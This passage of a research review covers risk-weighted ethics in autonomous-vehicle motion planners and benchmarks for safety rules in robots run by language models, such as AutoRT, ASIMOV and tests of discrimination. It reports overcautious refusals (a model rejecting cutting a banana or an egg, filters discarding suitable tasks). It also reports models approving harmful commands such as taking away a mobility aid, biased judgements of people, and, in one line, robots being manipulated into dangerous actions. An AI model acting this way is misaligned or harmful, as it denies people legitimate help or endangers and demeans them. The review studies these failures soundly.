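The car passes closer to the cyclist if its planner minimises total risk, and closer to the truck if the planner protects the person at greatest risk. The planner's measure of worst harm is the same for both paths, because it ignores the probability of a collision and the harm to the cyclist in a collision would be 0.8 either way.

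### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues used 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios to compare their ethical planner, set to equal weights, with one planner that minimised only the risk to its own car and another that did not consider risk. The ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the first alternative did, with a similar risk to the car.

Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated the test with weights from a survey and also tried each principle separately. The figures below are the harm from all simulated accidents, added up on the scale from 0 to 1 per person:

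| Planner | Own car | Everyone else | Of these, pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Survey mixture | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk considered | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the mixture more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm to the automated car, but harm to the car's passengers rose by only 0.51, while harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07.

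The fairness terms added little benefit over minimising total risk alone. The mixture reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by another 0.08 but increased total harm by 0.31. Used by itself, the principle meant to protect the worst-off caused pedestrians and cyclists more than three times as much harm as minimising total risk did, probably because a planner that ignores probability gives no weight to making a serious collision less likely.

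Setting a maximum acceptable risk made more difference. A limit of 1 in 100,000 reduced the mixture's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but with a limit ten times stricter the total was 12.73. Geisslinger suggests that very cautious driving caused accidents because the simulated road users did not react to the car and could run into it from behind.

The scenarios also included many deliberately dangerous situations, so these totals do not predict injuries on real roads. The responsibility term did not affect the results, since it makes little sense when other road users cannot respond.

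Computing time limits where such a planner can run, because it is meant to produce a new path ten times a second. On one core of a laptop processor, predicting the movements of five road users and working out where they could legally go took about 107 milliseconds, longer than the 100 available. Each candidate path then took another 2.7 milliseconds. Estimating collisions and harm took most of the time, while calculating the ethical cost itself accounted for only about 0.1% of the extra work. Faster code and parallel processing could shorten these times considerably. Geisslinger had not yet tested the planner on a vehicle.

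### Work in 2025 and 2026

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used a similar measure of risk to train a driving agent on recorded traffic. The agent learns to drive efficiently while keeping its expected total ethical risk below a threshold. They report that the agent reduced this risk more than the comparison methods did and still drove well. However, a limit on the expected total is weaker than a control barrier function, because an agent can stay within the limit on average and still make some dangerous manoeuvres.

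Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise Geisslinger's planner for calculating risk only from the automated car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have calculated that it has enough room, but that driver does not know what the car will do. They therefore had the car estimate how uncertain other people were about its movements. In 683 simulated scenarios, they tested minimising the risk calculated from the car's point of view, the risk calculated from other people's, and the average of the two.

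Using the average raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with the selfish version, and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Considering only other people's view gave the worst overall result, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently helping them more. The car also adapted to how well other drivers could predict its path. In one merging scenario, it took a narrow gap when they could predict its path well and waited for a larger gap when they could not.

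Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. As in Geisslinger's tests, the other road users did not react to the car. On a real road, a driver surprised by the car might brake or swerve, which could change the risk for everyone.

A delivery robot has no passengers, so a hospital can set it to protect people even when doing so damages the robot. It may still have to divide risk among those people, for example when it can pass closer to either a patient on crutches or a nurse carrying hot tea.

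### Moral choices in the weights

Critics of risk-based planning can object that choosing the weights is a moral decision, though it looks like a technical one. In the example with the cyclist and the truck, the planner passes closer to the cyclist only if the weight on average risk is more than ten times the weight on equality. An engineer adjusting the car for a smoother ride could push the ratio above ten without realising that this had doubled the cyclist's risk.

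Geisslinger asked 247 people nine questions about how to distribute risk. Their answers implied average weights of 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for worst harm and 11.7% for equality. With these weights, the car would drive closer to the truck. But the participants were not a representative sample, and their views varied widely. Geisslinger acknowledges that an average of conflicting views is a compromise rather than a consensus. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book in which Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue that the public has to make such decisions whether it wants to or not.

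Errors in estimating harm can also change the answer. If a collision with the truck would harm the passenger by 0.35 instead of 0.5, passing closer to the truck also gives the lower total. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that detailed calculations of harm are worth much when a car's sensors may misclassify a cyclist. Their ranking of collisions needs less information, but it would treat a slight bump to a pedestrian as worse than a crash that kills someone in another car. Geisslinger notes that his model includes errors in predicting how other people will move, but not errors in detecting those people.

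A controller also has no variable for dignity, which no sensor can measure directly. *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione, 2021) extends a list of ethical requirements for driverless cars to other robots. It adds deception, which matters for companion robots, and assigns dignity to the whole system of people and technology around a robot. A controller could keep a robot's hand away from a patient while its speech software led her to believe that the robot loved her.

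Defenders of explicit weights reply that people can at least inspect and debate them. Gerdes and Thornton argue that costs and constraints let programmers, regulators and road users discuss a car's priorities openly. In Geisslinger's planner, for example, the published formula averages total risk over all road users but does not average the responsibility term. With four road users, a pedestrian judged 50% responsible for the danger would have a weight of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so the planner would count her risk as a benefit. Geisslinger and colleagues say they intended to prevent this, so it may be a slip in the notation. Anyone can find it by reading two equations, whereas the same flaw in a neural network might show up only in how the car drives.

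This advantage depends on companies publishing their formulas and weights, which they may want to keep secret. Geisslinger suggests that regulators could also test cars in scenarios where different ethical principles lead to clearly different paths. In some of his simulations, these paths were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. A regulator could then tell which priorities a car follows without seeing its code, though someone would still have to decide which priorities are acceptable.

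## Ethical behaviour trained into robots run by AI models

A motion planner can use a published formula to divide risk among road users, but the formula does not cover hazards such as handing hot tea to someone who is half asleep. Many newer robots run on large neural networks trained on text, images and recorded movements. These networks can often recognise hazards that no programmer listed. Developers try to turn this ability into safe behaviour by giving the network written rules or training it further on examples.

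### Slow reasoning and fast movement

A network large enough to interpret a ward scene is usually too slow to move an arm smoothly, so developers combine a slow model with a fast one. The humanoid maker Figure reported in February 2025 that the slow part of its Helix system runs 7 to 9 times a second and the fast part 200 times. NVIDIA's March 2025 paper on GR00T N1 reports rates of 10 and 120. Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model, also from March 2025, sends a robot 50 commands a second. A new camera image takes about a quarter of a second to affect those commands, during which a hand moving at 1 metre a second travels 25 centimetres.

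In Helix and GR00T N1, the slow part passes numbers rather than words to the fast part. Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, has a separate reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that this model talks to people, plans tasks lasting several minutes and tracks progress on them. It directs a vision-language-action model, which produces the movements.

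Suppose a hospital adds the rule "never hand a hot drink to anyone lying flat" to the reasoning model's instructions. The rule then reaches only part of the robot:

| Stage | What it receives | Whether it reads the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | The request, camera images and written rules | Yes |
| Vision-language-action model | Camera images and a short instruction, such as "hand her the cup" | Only if the instruction repeats it |
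| Joint controller | Target positions or torques | Never |

If the patient lies back after the reasoning model has sent its instruction, the arm may keep moving towards her until that model checks the scene again. The faster model, which moves the arm, may learn in training to pause without a written rule, if the people who demonstrated handovers always paused when someone lay back. An inspector would have to test for this behaviour, because reading the software would not reveal it.

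Developers therefore use other safeguards alongside training. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach in which the model reasons about safety before acting and separate low-level systems handle dangers such as collisions.

### AutoRT and the first robot constitution

Google DeepMind introduced the idea of a robot constitution, a list of written rules that a language model must follow when it chooses a robot's tasks. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) adapted it from Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticises its own answers against written principles. The researchers needed the rules because their robots chose their own tasks. Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings made about 77,000 attempts at tasks to collect training data.

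Each robot drove up to a group of objects, and one model described what the robot's camera showed. A language model then proposed tasks. In a second call, a language model rejected the unsuitable tasks and assigned the rest to a human operator or to one of the robot's own programs.

The constitution had three main kinds of rule. The general rules were based on Asimov's laws. The safety rules told the robot to avoid tasks involving people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, and electrical equipment. The third kind described the robot's body, for example that it had only one arm. A care robot could not use this constitution unchanged, because its job is to hand things to people.

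To test the rules, Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes containing people, sharp objects or lifelike toy animals. They included the constitution when the model proposed tasks, when it filtered them, at both stages or at neither. The figures below are the share of remaining tasks that were both safe and possible for the robot:

| How the model proposed tasks | No filter | Filter without constitution | Filter with constitution |
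|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt meant to produce unsafe tasks | 27% | 26% | 87% |
| Prompt without rules | 18% | 15% | 57% |
| Prompt with constitution | 70% | 67% | 83% |

A filter without the constitution helped very little. With the constitution at both stages, 5 of the 30 remaining tasks were still unsuitable, and the filter also rejected 10 of the 35 suitable ones. The test used five scenes, too few for precise estimates. The figures also group dangerous tasks with tasks the robot could not do, so a harmless task that needed two arms counted as a failure.

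The filter was less effective in ordinary scenes. The model proposed 259 tasks, of which 31 were unsuitable, and the filter caught 17 of those. The other 14 were meant for human operators, who refused them. Ahn and colleagues write that a prompt cannot guarantee that a language model will follow instructions, so they kept conventional safety controls and had one person supervise three to five mobile robots.

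### Rules and test questions generated from injury reports

People wrote AutoRT's constitution by hand, which limited how many situations it could cover. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues used AI models to write both the rules and the questions for testing them. They called the resulting collection ASIMOV.

One part started with ordinary pictures from homes and offices. A model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The first model then invented several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw to cut a table might be acceptable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing that table. The model also wrote a rule against each bad outcome, for example "I shall never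 point a running chainsaw at any living being".

Another part came from reports of injuries treated in US emergency departments. A third part consisted of ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. The collection has almost 3 million instructions, of which 2,273 are set aside for evaluation, with 1,140 human labels. A model's score is the share of its answers that match people's judgements of whether an instruction is undesirable.

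The researchers merged the generated rules into constitutions, then had a model amend these by finding situations in which a rule gave a bad result and revising the rule. For example, Asimov's first law would forbid a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The amended version allows a robot to cause harm when doing so minimises harm overall.

They compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a second test, they inverted the model's own judgement of good and bad to see how much a constitution could achieve by itself:

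| Rules | Normal judgement | Inverted judgement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines called "Good Person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline result is the 84.3% average. With the model working normally, the same constitution improved agreement by only 4.1 percentage points, and the two-line constitution did slightly better. Even this small gain is uncertain because the questions differed with and without a constitution. Without one, the model was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is more ambiguous than asking whether it breaks a rule.

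The detailed constitution was much more useful when the model's own judgement was unreliable, because a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" leaves far less to that judgement than "be good" does. But its 128 rules had grown to almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. Hospital staff would struggle to review them, and a robot would take longer to process them before each decision.

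The same rules can also affect two models differently. On the questions about injuries, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. A set of six generated rules raised both scores, to 94.7% for Gemini and 93.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. That part of the benchmark has only 163 human labels, so a difference of a point or two may reflect only a few answers.

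Sermanet and colleagues also demonstrated a constitution on live video. The model correctly rejected using a knife on a hand, but it also rejected cutting a banana, which it classified as fragile, and an egg, which it classified as a living thing. The researchers regard cutting the egg as a moral question on which people disagree, and they want the people affected to review and edit any constitution before a robot uses it.

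### Newer models and newer tests

Models released in 2025 were good at recognising dangers described in words. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested them on ASIMOV-2.0, a revised benchmark that adds tests involving video and a robot's physical limits. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury from a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. Models did worse when a scenario included an action. The best models correctly judged the action's effect on the risk 74% of the time and the severity of the possible injury 66% of the time.

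The models also did worse with video than with text. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks fell by 40 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.1's by 27, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by less. For each of the 287 short generated clips, the models also had to name the last moment a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of clips. The models were judging recorded clips, but a robot on a ward would have to act before it could see how the scene ended.

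The third test measured whether models respected the robot's physical limits. For example, a model might be told that its robot cannot lift more than 20 kilograms, then asked to point to the objects in a picture that the robot can lift. Every picture contained at least one unsuitable object, and pointing to even one counted as a violation. The models violated the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often when it concerned the shape or type of the gripper. A care robot with this weakness could correctly explain that hot tea is dangerous and then choose a cup that its gripper cannot hold upright.

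Smaller, faster models generally scored lower, although robots often need them to respond quickly without a network connection. Models did better with more time to reason, but a robot cannot always wait. Jindal and colleagues also trained models on worked examples of reasoning about physical limits, and the trained models outperformed the general ones.

The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, was released with Gemini Robotics 2. According to Parada, it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls (requests to run a program or function) from the vision-language-action model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. In her announcement, Parada calls ER 2 the company's safest robotics model at following safety limits and detecting people nearby, but the scores are in a separate technical report.

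The company's other documents are more cautious. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the company's models should stop work when someone enters their operating area, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. *ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient, because testing a model does not certify the whole robot or settle what the robot may do at a particular site.

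### Tests for discrimination and harmful commands

A robot that injures no one can still treat people unfairly. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; journal version 2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues asked language models to act as a robot and described the people it met. In one task, the model completed a sentence about how much it would trust a person on a manufacturing job. The researchers changed only the description of the person, such as "blind" or "European", and calculated the probability of each possible answer. Other tasks included choosing a facial expression, rating a person as a security risk and deciding whom to ask for help.

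They tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model. Some results were:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expression | Sadness for blind, paralysed and Palestinian people, among others | Disgust for Jewish, Muslim, Christian and Iraqi people |
| Trust in a co-worker | Low for people described as blind, mute, paralysed or "gypsy" | Low for several groups, including Black and nonspeaking people |
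| Security risk | Usually close to no chance of "high" | At least a 70% chance of "high" for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people |

GPT-3.5 almost always chose to ask a non-disabled person rather than a disabled person to cook dinner, whatever the disability. On a hospital ward, a robot with these tendencies might show a sad expression whenever it met a blind patient, a reaction that disabled people have described as demeaning.

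Some of the bias was against socially dominant groups, such as white and able-bodied people, to whom both models tended to give a low rescue priority. Small changes in wording or combinations of characteristics could also change the answers. GPT-3.5 expected a "gypsy" person's room to be dirty but not a "Romani" person's, although the words refer to the same group. Mistral 7B gave a white autistic man about a 20% chance of having a dirty room, and a Black autistic man about 50%.

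These tests show what a model might do if a developer included personal characteristics in its instructions. Azeem and colleagues included them even when they were irrelevant to the task. A developer can avoid some of the problem by leaving them out, but a care robot handing a patient a cup may need to know that she is blind. Both models are also several generations old. The ASIMOV-2.0 tests used newer ones but measured physical safety, so they cannot show whether this bias has disappeared.

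In a second experiment, the team listed 31 harmful tasks, including blackmail, theft and taking away someone's mobility aid. Models rated how difficult each task would be for a robot and, in one version, whether it was acceptable. Four tasks were impossible to do accurately, such as sorting people into criminals and non-criminals by appearance. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model failed and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

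Azeem and colleagues took their standard from aviation, where one failure of a critical part is enough to ground an aircraft. A model failed if it rated even one harmful task as acceptable or feasible. This is a sensible basis for refusing to deploy a robot, but it does not measure how often a model would approve a harmful request. The feasibility criterion is harder to defend, because a robot arm can physically take away a walking stick. A model asked only about difficulty could correctly rate that task as feasible without recommending it.

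### Judging, refusing and moving

These results concern different abilities, though people often describe them all as robot safety. A model that judges a described scene correctly may still carry out a bad instruction. Even if it reliably refuses bad instructions, it may spill tea while carrying out a good one.

| Study | Judging a scene | Refusing or rejecting | Moving safely |
|---|---|---|---|
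| AutoRT | Not measured separately | Rejected unsuitable tasks proposed by a model | Robots moved, but the constitution test scored only proposals |
| ASIMOV | Judged instructions in text and images | Not measured in a robot carrying out tasks | Not measured |
| ASIMOV-2.0 | Judged risks in text and video | Avoided pointing to unsuitable objects, with many errors | Not measured |
| ASIMOV-Agentic | Predicts whether a task is possible | Refuses unsafe calls and asks for help | Stops short of the movement itself |
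| Azeem and colleagues | Chose responses to described people | Rated harmful tasks, without a robot to carry them out | Not measured |

None of these tests measured how hard a robot's arm pressed against a person or how far the arm moved after the person refused a cup. Neither did the test of the text-based governor described earlier. A hospital would therefore have to test both the model's judgement and the physical behaviour of the whole robot. For example, it could ask the robot to give tea to a patient who is lying flat, check that the robot declines, and then measure the arm's force and movement during the handover once the patient is sitting up.

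### Trained judgement compared with hand-written rules

The best argument for trained judgement is that it can cover situations the rules leave out. One question in ASIMOV describes a 68-year-old woman who plans to stand on a chair to reach a high shelf. The fictional Rose fell this way, and a team writing rules about alarms and medicines could easily overlook chairs. A model trained on a wide range of text and images may warn the woman even if no rule mentions furniture. It can also interpret "she'd rather not just now" as a refusal, a phrasing that a programmer would otherwise have to anticipate.

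However, the hospital loses the guarantee that a short list of formal rules can provide. The SLEEC enforcer made no errors in its tests, while Gemini 1.5 Pro with the 128 generated rules disagreed with people on about one question in eight. The comparison is unfair to the model, which had to interpret a scene, whereas the enforcer received each condition as true or false. But engineers can inspect how the enforcer gets from conditions to a duty, which they cannot do in the same way with a neural network.

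Mistakes are also harder to explain and correct when ethical behaviour is trained into a model. If the enforcer shows the next exercise to a patient who is in pain, an investigator can find the clause responsible and change it. A language model's explanation can cite an entry in its constitution, but that does not prove the entry caused the decision. Rewriting the entry may fix one case but also change the robot's behaviour in others.

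A hospital would also need to repeat its tests of a constitution after each model update, as with any retrained controller. Asimov's laws had opposite effects on two models, so the hospital cannot assume that a constitution tested with one version will work the same way with the next. Google DeepMind released its first Gemini Robotics model in March 2025 and had reached *Gemini Robotics 2.5* by November 2026, with two other main versions in between.

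People can manipulate robots run by language models into dangerous actions. Partly for this reason, Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate, protected "safety brain" that would check commands, but they have not built one.

A hospital can get some of the benefit at less risk by letting the model make the robot more cautious but never less. The model could slow the arm, refuse a task or call a nurse, while separate software kept the speed and force limits fixed. A wrong judgement by the model could then not make the arm exceed those limits. The model could still wrongly refuse to bring a patient water, much as AutoRT's filter rejected some suitable tasks along with unsuitable ones. The hospital would therefore also have to count the robot's refusals and have a nurse check on the patients it turned down.
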